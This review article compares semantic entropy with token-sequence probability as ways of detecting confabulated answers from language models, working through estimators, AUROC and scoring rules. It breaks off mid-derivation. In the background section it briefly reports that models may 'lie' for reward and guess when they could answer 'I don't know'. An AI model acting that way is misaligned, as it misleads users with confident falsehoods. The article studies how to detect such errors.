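# Meanings or token sequences: which uncertainty reveals confabulation in language models?

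## Background: sampled answers, entropy and confabulation

A large language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. When asked a factual question, it usually produces a fluent answer, whether or not its training supplied the fact. Researchers call any fluent output that is false or unsupported a *hallucination*, whatever its cause. Because false answers read as smoothly as true ones, machine learning researchers develop detectors that assign an uncertainty score to a question or an answer, in the hope that high scores go with wrong answers. Many detectors need no reference answer or outside facts, and instead use several answers to the same question or, where the provider makes them available, the probabilities the model assigned to each word.

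### Confabulation

The word "hallucination" now covers nearly every kind of error a language model makes, and different errors may need different detectors. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the term *confabulation* for one kind of error, a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. By arbitrary they mean that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number used to initialize the program's random choices.

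In their example, a model is asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on the G12C mutant form of the protein KRAS. Given identical instructions each time, the model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D, a different mutation. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the researchers' group at Oxford, turns the definition into a test by asking the question again with a new seed and checking whether the answer changes.

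An answer can be right or wrong on its own, but whether it is arbitrary depends on the range of answers the model might give to the same question. The run that produced G12C was therefore as arbitrary as the run that produced G12D, even though G12C happens to be correct. By comparing samples, a detector can flag the sotorasib question as one that the model answers unreliably, but it cannot tell which of the two mutations is the true target.

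Farquhar and colleagues leave out three kinds of error that may look the same to a user. A model can be consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception. It can "lie" in pursuit of a reward because training favoured a false answer. And it can fail systematically in its reasoning, or in applying what it learned to new cases. They leave these errors out because the mechanisms differ, and they expect the remedies to differ too. These errors also tend to recur unchanged in every sample.

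In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both stages of training lead models to guess when they could answer "I don't know". The first stage fits the model to the statistics of text. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, those statistics often provide no way to tell a true date from a false one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they predict that the model will answer at least a fifth of birthday questions falsely. The second stage is supposed to refine the model, but most of the tests that developers optimise for give a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. The researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July,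 15 June and 1 January.

Leading models still guess, at very different rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, includes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks earlier the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

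These percentages are shares of the questions each model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% applies to the other 42% and comes to about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. The figures also don't separate confabulation from other errors. Under the protocol in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers each of 3,000 questions once, without tools, and one run cannot show whether a wrong answer would have changed on the next.

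### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A model writes in *tokens*, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Very common strings and important words, such as numbers, usually have their own token. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the tokens written so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it picks a token that marks the end.

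The probability of a whole token sequence is therefore a product. Write $x$ for the question, $s$ for the sequence, $s_i$ for its $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ for the tokens before that one:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x), \qquad \ln P(s \mid x) = \sum_i \ln P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x).$$

Suppose a model gives the token "KRAS" a probability of 0.9, then "G12" 0.8, then "C" 0.6. Ignoring the end marker, the sequence "KRAS G12C" has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432. If "D" has probability 0.3 at the last step, "KRAS G12D" has probability 0.216. The remaining 0.352 is spread over all the other strings the model could have written, some of which give the same two answers in other words.

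*Sampling* picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so different seeds can lead to different answers. The *temperature* $T$ controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, and sampling becomes *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely token.

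Greedy decoding does not always find the most likely sequence. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has two possible continuations, each with probability 0.5, and B has one with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a sequence with probability 0.30, missing the sequence through B that has probability 0.36.

Farquhar and colleagues measured the spread of answers by sampling at temperature 1. They excluded improbable tokens in two common ways, drawing only from the 50 most likely tokens and only from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to 0.9. They then sampled one more answer at temperature 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best answer, and graded it as right or wrong. The graded answer is therefore not one of the answers used to calculate the uncertainty score. Users cannot always choose the temperature. TecAdmin's *November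 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells developers to leave the setting out for Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who wants samples from that model at temperature 1 has to accept whatever temperature the provider has chosen.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over a set of possible outcomes. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

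The unit of entropy is the *nat* when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the sotorasib question has three possible answers, KRAS G12C, KRAS G12D and EGFR (another protein that cancer drugs target), with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to an entropy of 0.90 nats. Three equally likely answers would give ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three outcomes. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 0.11 nats, and complete certainty would give 0.

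The formula has no term for truth, so it returns 0.11 whether the answer with probability 0.98 is right or wrong. Entropy can also be high when the model doesn't lack knowledge. "Name a city in France" has hundreds of correct answers, and a model that has learned them all may spread its probability widely. Statisticians distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is inherent in what is being predicted, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from limited information. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate the two, so their scores are easiest to interpret on questions with one correct answer.

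### Length

Each extra token multiplies a sequence's probability by a number no greater than one, so longer sequences generally have lower probabilities. If every token has probability 0.9, a five-token answer has probability 0.59 and a twenty-token answer has probability 0.12. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.53 and 2.11, so by that measure the longer answer looks four times as uncertain, even though every token in both answers has the same probability.

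The usual correction is *length normalisation*, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. Both answers then score 0.105. Farquhar and colleagues use this correction and interpret it as an assumption that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. They report that it has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

The assumption can produce a misleading ranking. Suppose a twenty-token sentence has nineteen filler tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, and one token, which carries the fact, with a probability of 0.3. Its normalised score is 0.07, lower than the 0.105 of the five-token answer, so it ranks as more certain even though its fact is doubtful. Without normalisation the order reverses, as the sentence scores 1.40 and the five-token answer 0.53. Each added filler token dilutes the doubtful one in the average, but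 it also adds to the plain sum, which makes longer answers look less certain.

### Scoring a detector

To test a detector, researchers take questions with known answers, mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, and check whether the wrong ones received the higher uncertainty scores. Here is a toy case with five questions:

| Question | Model's answer | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 1.1 |
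| 2 | right | 0.6 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.5 |
| 4 | right | 0.3 |
| 5 | right | 0.0 |

The most common summary is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. The wrong answer to question 1 scores higher than all three right answers, and the wrong answer to question 3 scores higher than the right answers to questions 4 and 5 but not question 2. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 1. Doubling every score, or measuring in bits instead of nats, doesn't change the AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores.

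*Rejection accuracy* is closer to how someone might use a detector. The system refuses to answer the questions with the highest uncertainty, and rejection accuracy is its accuracy on the rest. The toy model is right on 60% of the questions when it refuses none. Refusing question 1 raises accuracy on the remaining four to 75%. Also refusing question 2, which the model had right, lowers accuracy to 67%, and refusing question 3 as well raises it to 100%. Farquhar and colleagues summarise accuracy across refusal levels as the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC). AURAC depends more than AUROC does on the model's underlying accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time will have a high AURAC even with a useless detector, so AURAC is better for comparing detectors on one model than for comparing models.

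Both measures use labels that mark answers as wrong but don't record whether a wrong answer was arbitrary. If question 3 were a learned misconception that received a score of 0.0, the AUROC in the toy case would drop to 0.58 even though the method had missed no confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on how well their method finds confabulations. For a user who only wants to avoid wrong answers, the unadjusted figure is still the relevant one.

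### The quantity to estimate

Entropy is calculated over a set of possible outcomes, and for a written answer those outcomes can be token sequences or meanings. A model assigns probabilities to token sequences. "KRAS G12C" and "The drug targets KRAS G12C" are different sequences that give the same answer, so entropy over sequences rises when the wording varies, as well as when the facts do. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compute entropy over meanings, which they call semantic entropy. Other researchers defend using the probability of the token sequence itself or combine it with information about meanings, and some think disagreement between samples is the wrong thing to measure. The choice matters because different measures can rank the same questions differently, and the ranking determines which answers a system withholds.

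## The case for measuring uncertainty over meanings

Someone who asks for the capital of France usually doesn't care whether the reply reads "Paris" or "It's Paris". Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, based the first version of semantic entropy on that observation. A year later Farquhar and colleagues, including Kuhn and Gal, changed the formula and tested the method more widely. Both papers argue that a model that splits its probability between two such wordings is not uncertain in any way that matters, even though the entropy over its token sequences is high.

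### The argument from paraphrase

Standard measures of uncertainty come from problems whose possible outputs are mutually exclusive. If an image can belong to only one class, a classifier that splits its probability between class 17 and class 29 is uncertain about what the image shows. Written answers are different because almost every sentence has paraphrases. When a language model splits its probability between two sentences, they may make different claims or express the same claim in different words.

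Kuhn and colleagues distinguish three ways sentences can match. Lexically equivalent sentences use the same words, syntactically equivalent ones have the same grammatical form, and semantically equivalent ones mean the same thing. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France" have the same form but contradict each other. "France's capital is Paris" has a different form from the first sentence but the same meaning. A model's token probabilities depend on the exact wording, while a person who acts on the answer relies on its meaning. Kuhn and colleagues connect this to trust, arguing that a system can be reliable if the wording of its answers varies from one run to the next, but not if the meaning does.

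The mismatch goes back to Claude Shannon's theory of communication, where the entropy formula originated. The mathematician Warren Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, warned that in this theory information "must not be confused with meaning", since a weighty message and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of it. The spread over strings was the right quantity for Shannon's purpose, because an engineer who transmits a sentence has to deliver every character.

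Before semantic entropy, researchers had met the same problem in multiple-choice tests. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out that "computer" and "PC" compete for a fixed total of probability. If a test lists only "computer", any probability the model gives to "PC" isn't counted, and a wrong option can score higher. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this loss by subtracting the probability of each listed string from the total probability of all its synonyms, then adding up the differences. It also notes that competition among wordings cannot change which option wins when the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two.

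Whenever a model splits one meaning among several wordings, its entropy over token sequences rises, even if its top answer stays the same.

### Splitting sequence entropy in two

It is possible to say exactly how much it goes up. Let $S$ be the token sequence that the model produces for a question $x$, and let $C$ be the meaning cluster that contains it. The chain rule of information theory, which *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) restates, holds that the joint entropy of two quantities is the entropy of one plus the entropy that remains in the other once the first is known. Here the sequence fixes the meaning, so knowing both is the same as knowing the sequence, and the joint entropy of $S$ and $C$ is just the entropy of $S$. Therefore

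$$\underbrace{H(S \mid x)}_{\text{sequence entropy}} = \underbrace{H(C \mid x)}_{\text{semantic entropy}} + \underbrace{H(S \mid C, x)}_{\text{wording entropy}}.$$

The last term is the average entropy of the possible wordings of a meaning, with each meaning weighted by its probability.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary models that answer the question about France. Both give their three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The wording entropy in the last row follows from the chain rule:

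| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| Probability 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| Probability 0.1 | London | London |
| Sequence entropy (nats) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Semantic entropy (nats) | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Wording entropy (nats) | 0 | 0.62 |

The second model's two Paris answers have the same meaning, with a combined probability of 0.9. The entropy over meanings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.33. Within the Paris cluster, the two wordings have shares of 5/9 and 4/9 and an entropy of 0.69, which becomes 0.62 when multiplied by the cluster's probability of 0.9. The unrounded parts add up to the sequence entropy of 0.94. Sequence entropy gives both models the same score, although the first splits almost evenly between Paris and Rome and the second names Paris nine times in ten.

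Other measures computed over strings have the same defect. The margin between the two most likely strings is 0.1 for both models, but the margin between the two most likely meanings is 0.1 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Kuhn and colleagues tried the string margin on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage, and it did barely better than guessing. They attribute this partly to paraphrase, though their printed examples don't show the problem. The margin is 0.90 between "Thomas Edison" and "Edison" and 0.36 between "Thomas" and "George", so it correctly indicates less uncertainty in the first case.

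Wording entropy is never negative, so semantic entropy cannot exceed sequence entropy. If wording entropy were the same for every question, subtracting it from sequence entropy would lower every score equally, so the ranking and the AUROC would not change. Measuring over meanings therefore helps only if wording entropy differs between questions for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is wrong.

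Farquhar and colleagues print four questions that show the ranking change. They put them to LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, and list three sampled answers to each. If each listed answer counts for one third, the entropies are:

| Question | What differs among the three answers | Sequence entropy | Semantic entropy | Wording entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sector of construction includes refineries and mills? | The wording | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
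| What does the protein STARD10 do? | The claim, every time | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Which country has fado as its national music? | A pair of quotation marks | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| When did BSkyB's digital service launch? | "1998" once, "1 October 1998" twice | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

A detector that flags sequence entropies above 0.8 would flag the first two questions, and one that flags semantic entropies above 0.3 would flag the second and fourth. These results match the verdicts that Farquhar and colleagues report for the two measures. The model was right on the first question, about construction, and wrong on the second, about STARD10, so measuring over meanings removes a false alarm on the first and still flags the error on the second. It adds a false alarm on the fourth, where the model's answer was right but the clustering step treated a year and a date in that year as different meanings.

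### What the argument assumes

Farquhar and colleagues make a fairly modest claim, that for detecting confabulations uncertainty over meanings is "more important" than uncertainty over tokens. Their method goes further and discards wording entropy altogether. That costs nothing only if wording entropy carries no information about error once the distribution over meanings is known:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{meaning distribution, wording entropy}) = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{meaning distribution}).$$

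The chain rule holds whether or not uncertainty about wording helps detect confabulation, so it cannot justify discarding that uncertainty. Wording could help. Suppose a model has seen some facts so often that it states them in the same words each time, but varies its wording for facts it has only half learned. Among questions with the same spread of meanings, those with more varied wording would then be answered wrongly more often, and a detector that ignored wording would miss the difference.

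*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the distribution over meanings is itself informative. The study sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. It then checked *calibration*, which means that answers given with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models (those trained only to predict text, before any training as an assistant) were well calibrated when they answered directly.

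This held whether the model answered in a word or phrase or in a full sentence. A sentence can be worded in more ways, but this did not disrupt the relation between confidence in a meaning and accuracy. That result is an average over whole datasets, however. A direct test of the assumption would compare questions with the same distribution over meanings but different amounts of wording entropy, and Nakkiran and colleagues did not make that comparison.

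Calibration was worse under conditions closer to everyday use. Many models trained further as assistants were overconfident. In one family of models, fine-tuning on example answers harmed calibration only a little, but later training on preferences between answers harmed it a lot. Reasoning step by step before answering also broke calibration on mathematics problems. A detector could still work despite poor calibration, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. That order would stay the same if further training narrowed every distribution to the same degree, but it would change if training narrowed the distributions of wrong answers more than those of right ones.

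A second assumption is that answers should count as different only when they differ in meaning. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) replaces this assumption with a more general rule from decision theory. The user specifies a loss, which is how bad it is to receive one answer when another is correct. The uncertainty is then the smallest expected loss that any available answer could achieve under the model's own distribution. If the loss is 0 when two answers mean the same and 1 otherwise, the uncertainty is one minus the probability of the most likely meaning. This gives an uncertainty of 0.5 for the first model in the Paris example and 0.1 for the second. On this view, measuring over meanings is right when the user's loss depends only on meaning.

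Wang and Holmes describe two kinds of task where meaning alone does not capture what the user cares about. In style transfer, the model rewrites a text in another style, so the user also cares about form. In the other kind, the model gives the same answer each time but varies the supporting facts. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, and every reply names Paris and adds one of four true facts about the city, each equally likely. No reply entails another, so the four count as separate meanings, and the semantic entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, even though every reply gives the same capital. Farquhar and colleagues reduce this problem in their main tests by asking for "a single brief but complete sentence". For short answers to factual questions, meaning is a good stand-in for what the user cares about.

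Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, reach semantic entropy by a different route that reveals a third assumption. They treat the model's parameters $w$ as one setting among many alternatives $\tilde w$ that the training data could support, and write the total uncertainty over meanings as

$$\mathrm{E}_{\tilde w}\big[\mathrm{CE}(p_w, p_{\tilde w})\big] = H(p_w) + \mathrm{E}_{\tilde w}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, p_{\tilde w})\big],$$

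where $p_w$ is the distribution over meanings under the given model, CE is cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The first term on the right is semantic entropy, which they class as aleatoric. The second is epistemic. It measures how much the alternatives disagree with the given model, and it is very hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters.

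A semantic entropy near zero shows that one trained model's answers to a question nearly always have the same meaning. A different model that fitted the same data equally well might give answers with a different meaning just as consistently. Farquhar and colleagues attribute confabulation to a lack of knowledge, but their score can detect that lack only when it makes the model's answers vary in meaning, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai.

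### The algorithm

The method has four steps.

The program samples several answers to the same question from one model, changing only the random seed, and records the probability of each token. Most tests in both papers used ten answers. Kuhn and colleagues got the best detection at a temperature of 0.5, which they say balances covering more of the possible meanings against keeping the answers accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to the sampling scheme. Temperature does change the size of the scores. For three single-token answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the entropy from 0.90 nats to 0.59.

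The program next clusters the answers by meaning. The first answer starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with the first member of every cluster and adds it to a cluster if the two answers entail each other. An answer that matches no cluster starts a new one. A second language model judges entailment, and it sees the question along with the answers, because an answer such as "Paris" entails nothing without the question. Using only one member per cluster reduces the number of comparisons, and is valid as long as two answers that each mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other. Ten answers need at most 45 pairwise comparisons, each in both directions.

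*Sum.* The probability of a meaning is the total probability of all the sequences that express it:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x).$$

*Take the entropy.* The entropy formula then applies to meanings instead of sequences:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x).$$

No program can carry out the last two steps exactly, because the sums run over every possible sequence and meaning, and the program has only the ten answers it drew. It needs an *estimator*, a formula that approximates the true value from the sample.

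### How the estimator changed

The formula that Kuhn and colleagues printed in 2023 averages over the clusters found in the sample and gives each cluster equal weight. With $|C|$ clusters $C_1, C_2, \dots$ it is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \ln P(C_i \mid x).$$

They describe it as an unbiased estimator of semantic entropy, but it does not reproduce their own Paris example. The clusters have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whose negative logarithms, 0.11 and 2.30, average 1.20. The paper's table lists 0.33. The entropy of two outcomes cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so 1.20 is not a possible value.

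Aichberger and colleagues trace the error to averaging over clusters. An average of negative logarithms estimates an entropy when each term comes from a random draw, because likely outcomes then appear more often and count for more. If nine of ten draws are Paris and one is London, the average over answers is (9 × 0.11 + 2.30)/10, or 0.33. The 2023 formula instead counts Paris and London once each, so the rare meaning has as much influence as the common one.

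This can reverse a ranking. Under the 2023 formula, a model that divides its probability equally between two cities scores 0.69, while the model that answers Paris nine times in ten scores 1.20. The formula also nearly erases the contrast the Paris example was meant to show, since the model whose answers vary between Paris and Rome scores 1.30.

Farquhar and colleagues replaced the formula in 2024. The new one weights each cluster by its probability, after rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one:

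$$\mathrm{SE}(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \bar P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln \bar P(C_i \mid x), \qquad \bar P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{P(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_j P(C_j \mid x)}.$$

On the Paris example it gives 0.33. An even split between two cities still scores 0.69, which is now the higher of the two.

Rescaling is necessary because ten answers rarely cover all the probability, and because length normalisation can push the total above 1. Suppose "Paris" is one token with probability 0.5, and "It's Paris" is three tokens with a joint probability of 0.4. Dividing the log-probability of the longer answer by three turns 0.4 into 0.74, so the Paris cluster adds up to 1.24. If London has probability 0.1, rescaling gives 0.93 and 0.07, with an entropy of 0.27 instead of the 0.33 obtained without length normalisation. The result is a usable score, but it no longer estimates the entropy of the model's actual distribution,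 and the chain rule does not apply to it exactly.

The sum should also include each distinct string only once. Adding a string's probability every time it appears in the sample gives likely strings too much weight, because they have higher probabilities and also appear more often. If the ten answers are five of "Paris", four of "It's Paris" and one of "London", counting repeats would put the Paris cluster at 0.98 after rescaling and the entropy at 0.11.

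Aichberger and colleagues compared a weighted estimator with the one in the 2023 code. On TriviaQA, weighting raised the largest model's AUROC from 0.817 to 0.831. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it rose from 0.438, worse than guessing, to 0.864. Weighting may not account for all the gain, since they also found that their estimator worked better with unscaled probabilities inside the logarithm and rescaled ones outside it. Still, results from the 2023 formula are a poor guide to how well the underlying idea works.

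### Discrete semantic entropy

When Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, GPT-4 did not reveal its token probabilities. For such models they proposed *discrete semantic entropy*, which estimates the probability of a meaning by counting. If $n_i$ of the $M$ sampled answers fall in cluster $C_i$, then

$$P(C_i \mid x) \approx \frac{n_i}{M}.$$

Suppose ten answers to the sotorasib question split six, three and one among KRAS G12C, KRAS G12D and EGFR. These shares match the probabilities in the earlier example, so the discrete semantic entropy is again 0.90 nats. If all ten answers are worded differently, the entropy computed the same way over sequences is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. The difference of 1.40 nats is wording entropy. Any other question with ten differently worded answers would also have a sequence entropy of 2.30 nats, even if all ten meant the same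 thing.

Farquhar and colleagues report that the discrete version performs about as well as the weighted one, and the two converge as the number of samples grows. With few samples they can differ, and the discrete version, which counts samples, can be more accurate. Suppose a model gives two meanings a probability of 0.5 each. It always states the first in the same words, but spreads the second over fifty wordings with a probability of 0.01 each. A typical sample of ten contains the first string five times and five different wordings of the second meaning. Counting gives an even split and the correct entropy of 0.69. Without length normalisation, the weighted formula adds up 0.5 for the first meaning but only 0.05 for the second, because it misses the other 45 wordings, and the resulting entropy is 0.30. The weights make the estimate depend on variety of wording, which the method was designed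 to remove. Kuhn and colleagues concede a related weakness, that semantic entropy still gives too much weight to the likelihoods of words that don't carry the answer.

The discrete version requires only the text of the answers, and later researchers often use it as the standard one. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations, uses cluster shares and divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, so scores run from 0 to 1. The sotorasib example would score 0.39. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) also defines semantic entropy over the observed shares, and lists two limitations. A small sample may miss plausible meanings, and sorting answers into separate clusters discards degrees of similarity, so a slight difference in meaning counts as much as a contradiction.

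*HalluScan* treats low semantic entropy as a sign of factual grounding, while *From Tokens to Semantics* cautions that such measures offer little evidence when a model keeps repeating the same wrong meaning. Farquhar and colleagues are closer to the second view, since they state that their method does not guarantee factuality.

### Why the authors do not train a detector

Farquhar and colleagues prefer an *unsupervised* measure, one that needs no labelled errors, to a classifier trained on a model's right and wrong answers. Their main reason is that trained detectors fail on unfamiliar questions. A detector learns the patterns in its examples and works only as long as new questions follow them, but people most need a warning when the subject is new. Also, where human overseers cannot recognise an error, nobody can label it for a detector to learn from. A trained detector might, however, pick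 up errors that recur in every sample, which semantic entropy cannot do.

They tested this with a simple detector, a logistic regression that predicts whether the model's answer will be right. Its input is the model's last hidden state, the vector of numbers computed just before the model chooses a token. The detector got worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets, and semantic entropy outperformed it even when both sets came from the same dataset. Kuhn and colleagues add that trained detectors take more resources to build and are harder to reproduce. They lacked the hardware to replicate one earlier proposal that required further training of the language model itself.

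The method is unsupervised only in the sense that it needs no labelled examples of confabulation. It still needs labelled examples of entailment, because the entailment judge is a trained model, and the 2023 paper used one trained on labelled pairs of sentences. Kuhn and colleagues accept this and call the method a middle ground between purely probabilistic measures and using a language model as a judge. Anyone who deploys it must also choose the score above which the system refuses to answer, and needs some questions with known answers to predict how many errors that threshold will let through.

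Semantic entropy also predicted errors better than two methods that ask the model directly. In *P*(True), the model is shown its own sampled answers and one proposed answer, and the score is the probability that it replies that the proposed answer is true. The simpler method asks the model whether a claim is likely to be true. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that language models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had suggested, but are unaware that they have this knowledge.

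The conclusion is that the distribution from which a model draws its answers contains information about likely errors that its replies to a direct question do not express. This does not require anything like self-awareness. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for how the information gets there. Suppose a model put 70% of its probability on one meaning for each question in a large class, and that meaning was correct for only 60% of the questions. Lowering the probability of every wording of those meanings would improve the model's predictions of the training text, so training should already have made this correction if it was easy to learn. To make the correction, the model has to represent, before it produces the first token, how likely it is to give an answer with the favored meaning.

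They tested this by training small add-ons to predict a model's distribution over final answers from the question alone. On grade-school mathematics problems, models whose add-ons predicted this distribution well were also better calibrated. Jannik Kossen and colleagues provided related evidence in 2024, which *ShED-HD* (2025) describes. Their probes predict from the hidden states of a single answer whether discrete semantic entropy is high or low, without drawing further samples.

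Measuring the spread of answers may not always keep its advantage over a model's own report of its uncertainty. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues on models of up to 70 billion parameters, *P*(True) improved with model size. They suggest that it could become more competitive for very capable, honest models on subjects those models understand well, but add that these are not the cases where a good measure of uncertainty matters most.

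## The case for the probability of the token sequence

Semantic entropy requires about ten extra answers per question and a second model to compare them. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that one answer is enough. Their score, *G-NLL*, is the negative log-probability of the answer that greedy decoding produces. If a system already uses greedy decoding, the score takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes those probabilities while generating the answer.

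All three researchers had also worked on the corrected estimator for semantic entropy. They object that neither Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 nor Farquhar and colleagues in 2024 compared semantic entropy with the probability of a single answer. Others had tried such a score, called *maximum sequence probability*, but only as a baseline and without a theory to support it. Aichberger and colleagues derive it from the same theory that leads to entropy.

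### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against what then happens. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 and announces some probability $q$. The *logarithmic score* is a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability announced for the actual outcome, so it is $-\ln q$ if it rains and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. The forecaster therefore expects a penalty of

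$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. A rule is *proper* if announcing one's real belief gives the lowest expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if no other announcement does as well. Some plausible rules fail this test. If the penalty were one minus the probability announced for the outcome, the honest forecast would cost 0.42 on average and a forecast of certain rain only 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

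The *zero-one score* is 0 if the outcome that the forecaster rated most likely occurs, and 1 otherwise. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability 0.7 therefore expects a penalty of 0.3 for reporting any $q$ above 0.5. The rule is proper because an honest report always minimizes the expected penalty, but it is not strictly proper because 0.6 and 0.99 do just as well as 0.7.

Every proper rule gives a measure of uncertainty, which is the penalty that an honest forecaster still expects. Under the logarithmic score that penalty is 0.61 nats, the entropy of a 0.7 to 0.3 split. Under the zero-one score it is 0.3, the chance that the likeliest outcome fails to occur. A language model's answer can take the place of the weather, and the outcomes can be either token sequences or meanings, which makes four measures:

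| | Over token sequences | Over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | Sequence entropy | Semantic entropy |
| Zero-one score | One minus the maximum sequence probability | One minus the maximum cluster probability |

This derivation gives the maximum sequence probability the same theoretical justification as entropy, but it does not show that either is better at finding wrong answers. An example gives some reason to think the zero-one score suits that task. Suppose one model splits its probability equally between two answers, while another gives 0.5 to one answer and 0.001 to each of 500 others. The entropies are 0.69 and 3.80 nats. But if both distributions are accurate, the most likely answer is wrong half the time in each case, and the zero-one measure is 0.5 for both.

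The zero-one score also has its own version of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Let $s^*$ be the likeliest sequence under the given model $w$, and $\tilde s^*$ the likeliest under an alternative model $\tilde w$ that the same training data could support. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_{\tilde w}\big[1 - P_w(\tilde s^* \mid x)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{1 - P_w(s^* \mid x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{P_w(s^* \mid x) - \mathrm{E}_{\tilde w}\big[P_w(\tilde s^* \mid x)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

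The epistemic term is large when the alternative models assign high probability to answers that are improbable under the given model. Aichberger and colleagues drop this term because it is too hard to estimate, and users of semantic entropy also drop the corresponding term. Both measures therefore give a low uncertainty score to a false answer when the given model is confident in it.

### From the likeliest sequence to G-NLL

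Taking the negative logarithm of the maximum sequence probability gives

$$M(x) = -\ln \max_s P(s \mid x).$$

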